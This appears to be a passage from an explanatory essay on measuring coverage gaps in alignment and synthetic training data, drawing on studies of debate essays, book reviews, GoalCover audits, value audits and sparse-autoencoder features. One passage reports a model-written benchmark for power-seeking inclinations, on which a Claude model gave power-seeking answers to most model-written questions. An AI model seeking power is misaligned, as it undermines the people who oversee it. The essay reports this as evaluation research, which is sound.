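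Having the source probably helps people too. In another study the researchers cite, clinicians who read summaries alongside the source document found about half of the omissions. In a third study, radiologists found 62 percent of the omissions on average, but these were missing words that a reader could notice from the report alone.

Machine judges don't always do worse on omissions. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found that they did better on them in answers from mental-health chatbots, although the measure used depends on how common each kind of error is.

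### A dataset has no transcript

The fact-by-fact method can also be used on a single alignment example. In the case of the patient running out of alprazolam, a model could list what a good response needs, such as a tapering schedule, before seeing the actual answer. A judge could then check the answer for each item.

The clinical method starts by extracting a list of facts from the transcript, which exists independently of the note. A whole alignment dataset has no equivalent of the transcript. A judge can check each example for a listed situation, but if the generator writes the list, it may have the same gaps as the data.

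Even with a transcript, someone has to decide which facts belong in the note. A simple version of the method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 99 percent of clean notes, because no reasonable note would include them all. When two models graded the importance of facts without written guidance, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide, two graders from different model families reached 0.66. A developer who lists situations for a dataset will need similar guidance on which ones are essential.

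Transcripts also have gaps. If the doctor never asked about allergies, a note that doesn't mention them can pass every check, because the method covers only facts that came up in the consultation. Finding that omission requires a list of what a doctor should ask, and a coverage audit of alignment data needs a similar list.

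## Debate essays and fan fiction: comparing model text with human text

We might find omissions in a whole dataset by comparing it with a reference corpus of human writing, since there is no transcript to check it against. If people and models write about the same subject, anything that only the people wrote is a possible omission, even if nobody had thought to list it. Researchers have made this comparison with debate essays, book reviews and fan fiction. They studied what models write on request, so applying their results to alignment datasets is an inference.

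### Five models and 195 debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that invited several people to answer the same question in a few hundred words. They added 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the Boston Review. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, under three conditions:

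- With plain prompting, the model saw only the question and wrote each essay separately. The researchers then chose one representative main argument for each model.
- With diversified prompting, the model wrote a set of essays in a single reply, with instructions to vary the claims, support and structure as widely as possible.
- With position-guided prompting, the model also received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote from that person's perspective.

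Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. On a test set of 100 pairs, its match decisions agreed with those of each of two researchers 93 percent of the time.

An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Because the groups differ in size, Kim and colleagues calculate the chance that an argument would have no match in a random sample of up to five. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument. A sample of five that includes one of them also includes four of the other eight writers, so it has a 50% chance of leaving out the second, and the argument counts as half unique.

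By this measure, 65.3 percent of the human main arguments in the New York Times debates were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments under plain prompting. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. Each model had one representative argument, so these figures mainly measure how much the models agreed with one another, rather than how much any one model's arguments varied.

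The models' arguments were ordinary. Under plain prompting, 77 percent of them matched something a person had argued in the same debate. Memory of the original debates does not explain the result either. In six forums published between May 2025 and February 2026, too recently for some of the models to have seen them in training, 84.0 percent of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of model arguments.

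### The cleanliness debate

In one debate, nine people wrote about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Under plain prompting, all five models gave the same hedged answer, that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility, a goal that social anxiety and marketing encourage. Two of the nine people argued something similar.

When the researchers asked for variety, four of the five models also called for better education about handwashing, and four traced the obsession to nineteenth-century social changes and advertising. But only one model in five produced each of these human arguments:

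- Standards of hygiene differ between cultures, which leads to misunderstandings.
- Rigid control of suburban life is futile, and grace comes from accepting its messiness.
- Religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred, and psychology alone can't explain them.

Some models also produced arguments that none of the nine people had made, for example that Americans are careful about hygiene in private and dangerously careless in public.

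The hedged answer is sensible, but someone who read only the plain essays would not learn that the question has a religious side.

### What asking for variety recovers

With diversified prompting, a single model recovered between 50 percent (Claude) and 55 percent (Gemini) of the distinct main arguments that people made. Gemini missed nearly half of these arguments even though its own were more varied than the human ones, with 82 percent unique. It would have scored higher than the human writers on a diversity measure that compares texts only with one another.

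Pooling all five models raised recovery to 73.9 percent. The pool contained 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8 percent of those made by one person. These rates imply that about four fifths of the distinct human arguments came from a single writer. Recovery was also higher for debates with two clear sides (79.0 percent) than for open-ended ones (69.7 percent). The models were good at broad, direct answers but more often missed specific examples and narrow proposals.

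Other people might not have done better than one model. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with a second group of human writers, but their figures suggest that such a group would also miss many arguments. In a sample of up to five, 65.3 percent of human arguments had no match, so the other writers in the sample matched only about 35 percent. The comparison is rough because the two measures count arguments differently, but a recovery rate of 50 percent is hard to interpret without a human baseline.

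Variety in conclusions can also hide sameness elsewhere. In the two-sided debates, diversified prompting brought the share of model essays supporting the proposition to 49.6 percent, compared with 49.7 percent of human essays. An auditor who only counted the essays on each side would have missed that 66.4 percent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1 percent of the human essays.

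Models also gave a narrower range of supporting reasons. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0 percent of the human supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models' reasons under plain prompting and 22.9 percent under diversified prompting. People tended to cite a particular case, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while models more often cited unnamed research or recommended a general framework.

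Position-guided prompting did not fix this. When each model wrote in turn from the perspectives of different people, only 18.4 percent of its reasons were unique. A developer who gives a generator a list of human viewpoints may therefore get examples that state each viewpoint's conclusion but omit the reasons its holders would give.

### Judges that favour common arguments

Kim and colleagues next tested six automatic evaluators of the kinds developers use to select training data or rank models. Two were reward models trained on human preferences, two were judge models following established protocols, one scored the quality of arguments, and one was a reward model for creative writing. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose argument others had also made with essays whose argument was unique. They also checked which essay each evaluator preferred in pairs of human and model essays with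 equivalent main arguments.

| Evaluator | Debates favouring common arguments, human essays | Debates favouring common arguments, model essays | Debates favouring the model's essay when the argument was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100% |
| MT-Bench judge | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| WildBench judge | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| Argument-quality judge | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
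| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

All six models favoured common arguments in both human and model essays. Only the creative-writing model's preference, at 59.3 and 50.7 percent, was weak enough to be due to chance.

A judge with this preference removes more of the arguments that the generator already tends to omit. In the cleanliness debate, only one model wrote about religious purification, even when asked for variety. If a developer draws several essays and keeps the highest-scoring one, an essay on purification is more likely to lose than another one arguing for moderation. The next model then trains on data with even fewer rare arguments, as the earlier arithmetic on unequal acceptance rates shows. The table's percentages can't be used directly in that arithmetic because they are shares of debates, not acceptance rates.

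Common arguments may be common because they are better, and the study did not measure which arguments were sound. A judge that picks the more familiar argument could therefore be right in most of these comparisons. But a dataset selected through many such choices would still lose the unfamiliar arguments, even if each choice was reasonable.

The last column points to a problem with adding human-written examples where the generator has gaps. Five of the six evaluators strongly preferred the model's essay to a human essay making the same argument, so if the developer passes the new examples through the same filter, the filter may remove many of them.

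Models show a similar preference in moral questions. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 dilemmas and added compromises and other new options, some written by people and some by GPT-5. People chose the added options at similar rates whoever had written them, but the 15 models chose GPT-5's options substantially more often than the human-written ones.

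### Precision and recall for distributions

The debate study counted arguments one by one, which requires a judgment on every pair. Precision and recall are a more general way to compare two bodies of text. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced them for generative models because existing single-number scores could not distinguish a model that produced sharp images of only some digits from one that produced poor images of all of them.

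Let P be the reference distribution, such as human writing on a topic, and Q the distribution of the generator's texts. Le Bronnec and colleagues use a simple pair of definitions based on support:

Precision = Q(support of P)

Recall = P(support of Q)

Q(support of P) is the probability that a text from the generator is one the reference could also produce, and P(support of Q) is the probability that a text from the reference is one the generator could also produce.

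This definition of recall has a weakness when applied to language models, which give almost every text at least a tiny probability. Suppose half of the reference consists of dilemmas about giving advice and half of dilemmas about an assistant acting alone, and the generator writes 400 of the first kind for every one of the second. Its recall is still 100 percent, because both kinds lie in its support.

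Sajjadi and colleagues' original definition avoids this by comparing probabilities:

Recall(λ) = sum over all x of min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

A kind of text counts fully toward recall if the generator writes it at least λ times as often as the reference does, and partially if it writes it less often than that. With λ = 0.1, the advice dilemmas in the example contribute their full 0.5. The others contribute only 0.0025/0.1 = 0.025, so recall is about 52 percent. The matching formula for precision is the sum of min(λP(x), Q(x)), which is useful at large λ. At λ = 10 the generator's precision is 100 percent, because every kind of text it writes also appears in the reference.

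### Neighbourhoods around human texts

In practice nobody knows P or Q exactly, and no two essays are identical, so researchers need a rule for when one text is close enough to another. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, use the following procedure:

1. They split a collection of human texts at random into a reference sample, H, and a held-out sample of the same size. They draw an equally large sample, M, from a model.
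2. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. For each reference text, they measure the distance to its fifteenth-nearest neighbour among the other reference texts. The median of these distances becomes the radius, ε.
4. They draw a neighbourhood of radius ε around every reference text. Together these neighbourhoods form the human region.

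They then calculate two shares, where d is the distance from a text to the nearest member of a sample:

Coverage = (number of texts h in H with d(h, M) ≤ ε) / (number of texts in H)

In-boundary rate = (number of texts m in M with d(m, H) ≤ ε) / (number of texts in M)

Coverage plays the part of recall, and the in-boundary rate plays the part of precision.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers are close to every human answer except the belt, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

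The full study tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well below the strongest models of 2026. The models suggested uses for a rope, listed ten words as different in meaning as possible, and wrote short Harry Potter fan fiction. The table gives averages over the models and two sampling settings.

| Task | Model texts inside the human region | Human texts the models reached | Held-out human texts inside the region | Human texts the held-out sample reached |
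|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 94% | 35% | 90% | 89% |
| Ten unrelated words | 98% | 39% | 93% | 89% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 97% | 47% | 90% | 89% |

The held-out sample provides the baseline that the debate study lacked. In response to a question about a rope, 2,000 human answers covered 89 percent of the reference answers, while 2,000 model answers covered 35 percent. The model answers also fell inside the human region more often than the human answers did, because some people give answers unlike anyone else's. A judge that checked whether a person might have written each answer would therefore have rejected more human answers than model answers.

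The models did worst on the most unusual human answers. On the rope task, the best combination of model and setting covered 70 percent as many reference answers as the held-out people did. Among the 30 percent of reference answers least like the others, it covered only 41 percent as many as they did.

### What the measure can and can't detect

The exact percentages depend on the researchers' choice of radius and embedding model. With a much smaller radius, the models reached on average 21 percent as many rope answers as the held-out people did, compared with 76 percent at the largest radius tested. Average coverage stayed below the human baseline for every model and setting, so the finding that the models cover less than people do is more reliable than any single coverage figure.

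Closeness is also weaker evidence of similarity for long texts than for short ones. Two people and two judge models reviewed 600 pairs of nearest neighbours. They found rope answers clearly similar to the model's nearest answer 77 percent of the time when the measure counted the answers as covered, and 23 percent when it counted them as missed. Covered fan fiction passages clearly shared a theme with the nearest model story in 52 percent of judgments, and events in 32 percent. In alignment data, the method might count a dilemma about a hospital as covered because the dataset contains another hospital dilemma, even if the two involve different values.

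Comparing model text with human text lets readers look for patterns in what the model missed. Yang and colleagues did this for the model that covered the most fan fiction. Of the passages it covered, 89 percent named a character from the books, compared with 60 percent of those it missed. The missed passages were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the series, and they contained more sentence fragments. Some of this may come from the design of the test, since the models were told to write complete short stories, while people had written for a fan community without that instruction.

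The way researchers represent texts can hide a gap between them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real users of a chatbot with 24 models acting as users. Embeddings of the raw conversations made all the simulated users look close to real ones, because both groups used similar words about the same subjects. The researchers then had a model describe how each user behaved, for example whether they gave all their requirements at once or added them later. Comparing these descriptions revealed a large gap for every simulator.

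### Covering topics but missing perspectives

The result depends on the unit of comparison as much as on the radius. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared human and model reviews of the same books at two levels. They grouped sentences that made similar points, such as praise for a character, and called each group an aspect. A review's perspective was its mix of aspects, and they sorted these mixes into five clusters for each book.

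With plain prompting, Gemini 2.5's reviews covered 71.8 percent of the aspects in the human reviews and 28.5 percent of the perspectives. When it wrote each review as a different invented person, coverage rose to 97.9 percent of the aspects but only 33.8 percent of the perspectives. A held-out set of human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. The models could mention nearly everything readers mentioned, but they missed most of the ways readers combined those points.

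The figure for perspectives is less certain than the figure for aspects. Five clusters is a coarse division, and the mixes used sentence counts, so some of the difference may come from people's reviews varying more in length. The models were also older and smaller than the leading ones. Still, a dataset might pass a topic check in the same way, by mentioning honesty, loyalty and family duty often without showing how different people weigh them together.

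*Argument Collapse* and the book-review study deal with single texts, but conversations can show the same pattern. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared synthetic counselling dialogues with ESConv, a collection of human conversations. The simplest synthetic pipeline used fairly varied counselling strategies and emotion labels, but its dialogues varied the least in how clients moved from distress to recovery. Generating more of these dialogues could add surface variation without adding new ways for a client to recover.

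### Temperature, more samples and more models

A developer who finds low coverage might try raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. In Yang and colleagues' rope task, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 21 to 50 percent, while the in-boundary rate fell from 97 to 92 percent.

Raising the temperature works only up to a point. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that at most points in a sentence, only a few of the many thousands of words in the vocabulary are acceptable. A higher temperature gives more probability to rare acceptable words, but also to all the unacceptable ones. In their analysis, recall often rises at first and then falls as more of the output stops making sense. They recommend training models for recall, after which a developer can lower the temperature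 to regain precision.

Drawing more samples also increases coverage, though mostly of common answers. When the best model on the rope task gave 2,000 answers instead of 200, its coverage rose from 33 to 62 percent. But its coverage of the most unusual answers fell from 51 to 41 percent of what an equal number of people achieved.

Pooling models has limited benefit. When Yang and colleagues divided a fixed number of samples among all ten combinations of model and setting, the mixture beat the best single combination only on the word-list task, by one percentage point. When they kept all the samples, the pool was ten times the size of the held-out human sample but reached only 79 to 89 percent as many reference texts as the human sample did. Mehri and colleagues found that combining two simulated users helped when they behaved differently, but most of their simulators behaved alike.

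### Evidence closer to alignment data

No published study appears to have directly compared the prompts in a self-generated alignment dataset with prompts people wrote for the same purpose. The closest evidence comes from preference data, for which a person usually chooses between model-written responses.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked what happens when the responses annotators choose between are too alike. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators who would prefer the faith-based reply can't show that through their choices.

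The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to reflect different values. They also had 21 models answer the same 60 everyday prompts. They used two dimensions from research on global values, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41 percent of human preferences.

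Preference datasets typically show annotators up to four responses. When a model wrote sets of four in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets had at least one response that reflected traditional values, and 30 percent had at least one that emphasised security. The support argument therefore applies to human judges too.

The remedy was to instruct a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". The two rates rose to 60 and 53 percent, although the instruction named neither dimension. Models trained on data collected this way learned all four kinds of value much better than models trained on responses from 21 models. The generators could evidently write the missing responses but seldom did so by default. Even with the instruction, 40 percent of the sets had no traditional response.

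Two other studies concern text that resembles alignment data. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their judgments of real moral dilemmas. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent. In training data built from the models' explanations, a small set of values would settle many dilemmas.

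*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from October 2024, examined multiple-choice questions that test whether a model seeks power or has other risky inclinations. People wrote about a third of the 24,500 questions, and models wrote the rest. The researchers found it hard to tell whether a person or a model had written a random question. But in an embedding of the whole set, a simple boundary separated human from model questions with 99 percent accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku also responded differently to the two groups, giving power-seeking answers to 25 percent of the human-written questions on that topic and 88 percent of the model-written ones.

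Those questions are tests, not training data, and an early Claude model wrote them. The result also doesn't show that the human questions were better. The post reports errors in both sets, and a judge model gave the model-written questions a higher average score, 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2 for the human questions.

### Gaps in the human reference

A human corpus can be incomplete too. The New York Times debates had about five writers each. If one in ten potential contributors would make a certain argument, a group of five lacks it 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). Depending on the model, 40 to 52 percent of the diversified arguments had no human counterpart, and the small number of writers may explain some of these. Some may be valuable points that the invited writers didn't make, and others may be contrived. The overlap figures don't separate the two kinds, so someone has to read the arguments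 to tell them apart.

It matters who wrote the corpus as well as how many people did. Newspaper contributors, fans who publish their stories and people who review books online are all unusual groups. The age of the corpus matters too. Majer and colleagues used reviews collected by 2017 partly because no language model could have written them, which can't be assumed of a newer collection.

Almost no human reference exists for some situations. None of these corpora would have revealed the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety data, because people rarely write about a dilemma from the position of an AI with access to a company's email. Records of how people deploy assistants would be a better reference for tool use, but they cover only past deployments.

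A developer also wouldn't want to reproduce everything in a human corpus. People defend cruelty and repeat falsehoods, and a dataset meant to shape a model's conduct should not cover those views the way it covers reasonable disagreements about caring for a parent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that broader coverage is not automatically desirable. Matching human proportions may also be wrong, since a rare emergency can deserve more examples than its frequency alone would justify.

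The comparison is therefore most useful for finding requests that the dataset may be missing. It extends the earlier idea of probing a dataset with a real user's request to a whole collection of requests. People would then decide which of the unmatched requests belong in the dataset, and the generator could write examples based on those. To learn whether this had helped beyond the chosen requests, the developer would need to measure coverage again on human texts that the generator had never seen.

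## Auditing a dataset against a list of goals, values or features

Comparing a dataset with human writing can't reveal gaps in situations that people seldom write about. A developer can instead list what the dataset should contain and measure how well it covers each entry, as a reviewer checks a clinical note against a list of facts. In such a coverage audit, the judge may still read one example at a time, but gaps show up only when someone adds up the verdicts for each entry.

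### Scoring every example against every goal

Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, describe GoalCover, a Microsoft tool for auditing data before a developer uses it to train a model for a particular purpose. It works in four steps:

1. The developer states a goal, such as summarising legislation. A model asks clarifying questions and uses the answers to split the goal into subgoals, each narrow enough to judge separately.
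2. A judge model reads each example alongside each subgoal. It explains how well the example supports the subgoal and gives a score from 0 (irrelevant or counterproductive) to 1 (a direct demonstration).
3. The system averages the scores for each subgoal across the whole dataset.
4. If an average falls below a threshold, another model reads the explanations for the low-scoring examples, describes what is missing and recommends data to add.

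For a subgoal s and N examples, the average is

Ā(s) = (1/N) × sum over all examples x of A(x, s)

where A(x, s) is the judge's score. A single low score means little. A bill about fisheries should score 0 for healthcare terminology, and it may still be a good example of a bill. But if nearly every bill scores 0, the dataset probably won't teach a model to summarise healthcare law. The method needs many judgments, since 10,000 examples and 30 subgoals require 300,000 scores.

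### Deleting examples on purpose

To test the scoring, the researchers used datasets of legal summaries, programming tasks and medical questions, with three subgoals for each. They deleted the examples that matched keywords for one subgoal, such as "Medicare" and "hospital", and compared the average scores before and after. They report that scores fell by 25.6 percent on average for the targeted subgoals and 2.1 percent for the others.

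| Deleted examples | Share of examples kept | Targeted score before | Targeted score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills mentioning money | 25.4% | 0.577 | 0.400 | −31% |
| Healthcare bills | 47.0% | 0.232 | 0.022 | −91% |
| Machine-learning tasks | 96.2% | 0.090 | 0.076 | −16% |
| Web-development tasks | 91.4% | 0.141 | 0.128 | −9% |
| Cardiology questions | 93.6% | 0.068 | 0.050 | −26% |
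| Drug questions | 90.3% | 0.048 | 0.039 | −19% |

The six drops in the table average 31.9 percent, or 20 percent without the healthcare bills. But the targeted subgoal's score fell the most in all six tests, so the scores do respond to what is in the data.

A developer auditing a real dataset has no score from before the omission to compare against, only a threshold, and the paper gives no value for it. The researchers deleted every bill that matched their keywords for money, but the score for preserving monetary details was still 0.400. Six of the nine subgoals scored lower than that before any deletions, so a threshold high enough to flag the missing bills would have flagged those six as well.

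Some of those flags might be justified. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that the medical dataset, a set of research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, is a poor fit for their clinical goal. But the threshold alone can't separate a gap from a subgoal that always scores low.

### Averages and counts

Averages can also rank subgoals in the wrong order. Suppose 200 of 10,000 dilemmas show an assistant acting alone, and all 200 are excellent. Each scores 1 for that subgoal and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.02. Now suppose every answer is honest, but no dilemma makes honesty difficult. The judge gives middling scores for honesty under pressure, which average 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the first subgoal, which has 200 excellent examples, and pass the second, which has none.

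Counting the examples that score at least 0.8 gives 200 for acting alone and 0 for honesty under pressure, which is much closer to what the developer needs to know. Counts also work better than averages for long lists. If a dataset serves 50 subgoals equally and each example serves exactly one, every subgoal's average score is at most 0.02, no matter how good the data is.

GoalCover's own test produced a misleading average. Deleting the bills about money raised the average score for healthcare terminology by 21 percent, from 0.232 to 0.281. Only a quarter of the dataset remained, and the sum of its healthcare scores had fallen by 69 percent.

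Counts can overstate coverage. If the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of unrelated examples, a category absent from a dataset of 10,000 examples will appear to have about 100. Reading 20 of those would expose the mistake, because people can easily check whether an example belongs. Two hundred near-copies of one dilemma would also count as 200 examples.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, combine counts with how often each type of situation arises in use:

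B(τ) = sum of P(T) over every type T with fewer than τ examples

P(T) is the share of real use that belongs to type T. If B(5) is 0.2, a fifth of real use involves situations with fewer than five examples in the dataset.

B(5) was about 95 percent both for data from wearable sensors and for data from 275 hospital admissions. The figure depends heavily on how finely researchers define the types. In one sensor dataset, dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types, so each type had fewer examples and the measure rose. A developer could make almost any dataset look good or bad by redefining the types, so B(τ) is mainly useful for comparing datasets under one fixed list of types.

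### Training on the audited data

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested whether GoalCover's scores help in training. They trained Qwen-3-14B, an open model, to draw financial insights from government reports, and had another model grade its summaries from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Examples | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.21 |
| Original | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Filtered by subgoal scores | 4,375 | 4.12 |
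| Synthetic only | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Original plus synthetic | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Filtered plus synthetic | 6,584 | 4.20 |

Most of the improvement came from discarding more than half of the examples, which raised the grade from 3.77 to 4.12 but couldn't add anything the dataset lacked. Adding synthetic examples for the weak subgoals to the filtered data raised the grade by another 0.08. The researchers also graded the models on ten kinds of input, such as central-bank statements and very long documents. Adding the synthetic examples raised the grade for one kind, left it unchanged for three and lowered it for six.

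The synthetic examples alone beat an original dataset four times their size, which is better evidence for targeted writing. But the experiment tested only one model on one task, and it doesn't show that the new examples succeeded because they filled gaps.

### The entry nobody listed

All six deletions matched a subgoal already on the list, so the test can't show what happens when the list itself is incomplete. Summaries had to preserve monetary amounts, affected parties and implementation timelines under the experiment's legal goal, but only monetary amounts had their own subgoal. If the researchers had deleted every bill with a timeline, no score would have measured the loss.

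The researchers skipped GoalCover's questions for developers in this experiment and wrote the three subgoals themselves to represent what the questions would produce. A developer who answered the questions might have ended up with a longer list. The researchers argue that the clear separation between targeted and untargeted scores supports their way of splitting the goal. The separation does suggest that the subgoals are distinct, but it doesn't show that they cover the whole goal.

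A harder test would have one group write the list and another group, who had not seen it, choose what to delete. The share of deletions the audit detected would then depend on the list as well as the judge.

Developers can also estimate how many situations a list is missing by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose one team lists 30 situations, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it found 60 percent of all relevant situations, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so both teams probably missed about four.

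This calculation assumes that the teams' omissions are unrelated. Two teams from the same company, or two similar language models, tend to omit the same things, which makes the estimate too low. For example, in 2024 both teams might have listed dozens of chat topics and never thought of tools.

### Values in preference datasets

*Value Imprint*, an earlier audit by Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), used a list of values. The researchers searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields and sorted the values they found into seven groups. Five annotators then labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with preferred and rejected replies. The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

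Among the hand-labelled items, 37 percent concerned practical information and 31 percent concerned knowledge for its own sake. Justice and the rights of people and animals made up the smallest group, with 203 items (3.12 percent). According to the classifier, this group accounted for 1.76 percent of HH-RLHF, 0.17 percent of Alpaca GPT-4 (a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4) and 0.04 percent of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons.

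The smallest figures are the least reliable. In a human check of 500 items, the classifier chose the right value 84 percent of the time. The WebGPT figure is about 8 of 19,578 items, and classification errors could easily produce or hide that many.

The labels also show which value an item is about, but not whether the item handles that value well. In one item that counts towards justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" An audit that gives credit for this reply will overstate how well the data teaches respect for human rights.

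Each item has only one label, so the audit can't count conflicts between values. If a widower asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved his wife, an annotator could label the question "empathy" or "knowledge", but the difficulty is combining the two. A dataset could have thousands of items under each label and no example of this conflict.

### Deciding how much is enough

The 1.76 percent figure may not be too low. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that an uneven mix won't necessarily make a model perform badly, and they are more concerned about whether the data covers the different forms a value can take. They say that models for fields such as medicine should meet minimum thresholds for relevant values, but don't propose numbers.

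Counts are more informative than percentages. HH-RLHF's 1.76 percent is about 3,000 preferred replies, which could cover a wide range of cases. Alpaca GPT-4's 0.17 percent is about 88 items. Even 8 items may be enough in WebGPT, because developers built that dataset to improve answers to factual questions.

Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that accounts for rare but serious situations by multiplying P(T) by a weight for the harm a failure would cause. Someone still has to choose the weights and the minimum number of examples, τ, but these choices are explicit, so others can dispute them.

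A developer could set the minimum by experiment, training copies of a model with 0, 50 and 500 examples of a type and testing each copy on new cases. If performance levels off after 50, there is little reason to ask for 500. The minimum could even be zero, because models sometimes generalise from related data, as the difficult-advice experiment showed. But this method needs a test for each type, so it can't set a minimum for a type nobody has listed.

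### Missing features inside a model

A method from February 2026 takes its list from inside a language model, so people don't have to write the entries. The model represents each small piece of text as a long series of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large collection of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

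In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing 20 features for each piece of text. One feature responded to questions about whom to rob, and another to requests for help cheating in exams. Some features were useless for the audit, such as one that responded to the word "According".

The method then finds and fills gaps as follows:

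1. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly, summarises what they share, and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
2. The researchers run two collections of text through the model, the dataset they want to improve and an anchor corpus that represents the task.
3. They declare a relevant feature missing if at least one text in the anchor corpus activates it above a threshold and no text in the dataset does.
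4. For each missing feature, a model writes several texts from the feature's description. The autoencoder identifies one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
5. The model sees this pair as a guide and writes more texts. The researchers keep the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

The main experiment concerned a detector for harmful user requests. The researchers used 8,637 conversations from HH-RLHF as the anchor corpus, found 214 missing features, and added 200 synthetic examples. The detector's score rose from 38.97 to 62.60 on a scale where a perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores about 7. The best of seven other methods reached 58.83 with the same number of examples.

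About half of that gain did not depend on finding missing features. When the researchers wrote examples for randomly chosen features, the score reached 50.61. Targeting the missing features added another 12 points. When they instead clustered the model's raw activations and wrote examples for the poorly covered clusters, the score reached only 45.57.

The new data also raised reward models' accuracy in choosing the better response in safety comparisons from 52 to 76 percent. Gains on school mathematics problems were at most 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that reasoning may depend on several layers of the model, while their features come from only one. Weighing values against each other might also depend on several layers, though they did not test this.

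Asking for a missing feature did not always produce it. The synthetic examples for the detector activated 82 percent of the 214 features, but only 46 percent at a stricter threshold. In a further round, the researchers found 113 features still missing from the improved detector. Adding examples for some of these raised its score from 61.1 to 64.2.

By default, the method counts a feature as covered if at least one example activates it. A version that also used each feature's frequency did slightly worse, at 61.74. For this task, having some examples of each kind apparently mattered more than having them in the right proportions.

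### What the feature list can miss

The feature list can contain patterns no developer would have thought to write down, which is its main advantage over a list of goals or values. But the method detects a missing pattern only if the anchor corpus contains it, the autoencoder has a feature for it, and GPT-4o mini classifies that feature as relevant.

The anchor corpus is probably the most serious limitation when auditing alignment data. HH-RLHF consists of conversations, so comparing against it could not have revealed the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety data.

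Two people reviewed a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had labeled relevant and confirmed 84 percent of them for the detector. The researchers did not check the features it had rejected, so nobody knows how many relevant ones it left off the list.

Like a topic check, a feature count can hide missing combinations, because separate texts about honesty and family duty cover both features even if no text combines them.

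A different model's features may reveal more than a model's own. Llama's features improved the score of a detector based on Qwen2-7B by 1.6 to 5.1 points more than Qwen's own features did. A developer could therefore use another model's features as a partial check for what the generator and closely related models miss.

### Estimating what the generator has yet to show

Even without a list of what the dataset should contain, a developer can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of a generator's output remains unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that Good published it in 1953 and that it has since become a standard tool for estimating probabilities from limited samples.

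Suppose a generator writes 10,000 dilemmas, a developer sorts them into types, and 30 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next dilemma belongs to a new type is

f₁ / n = 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

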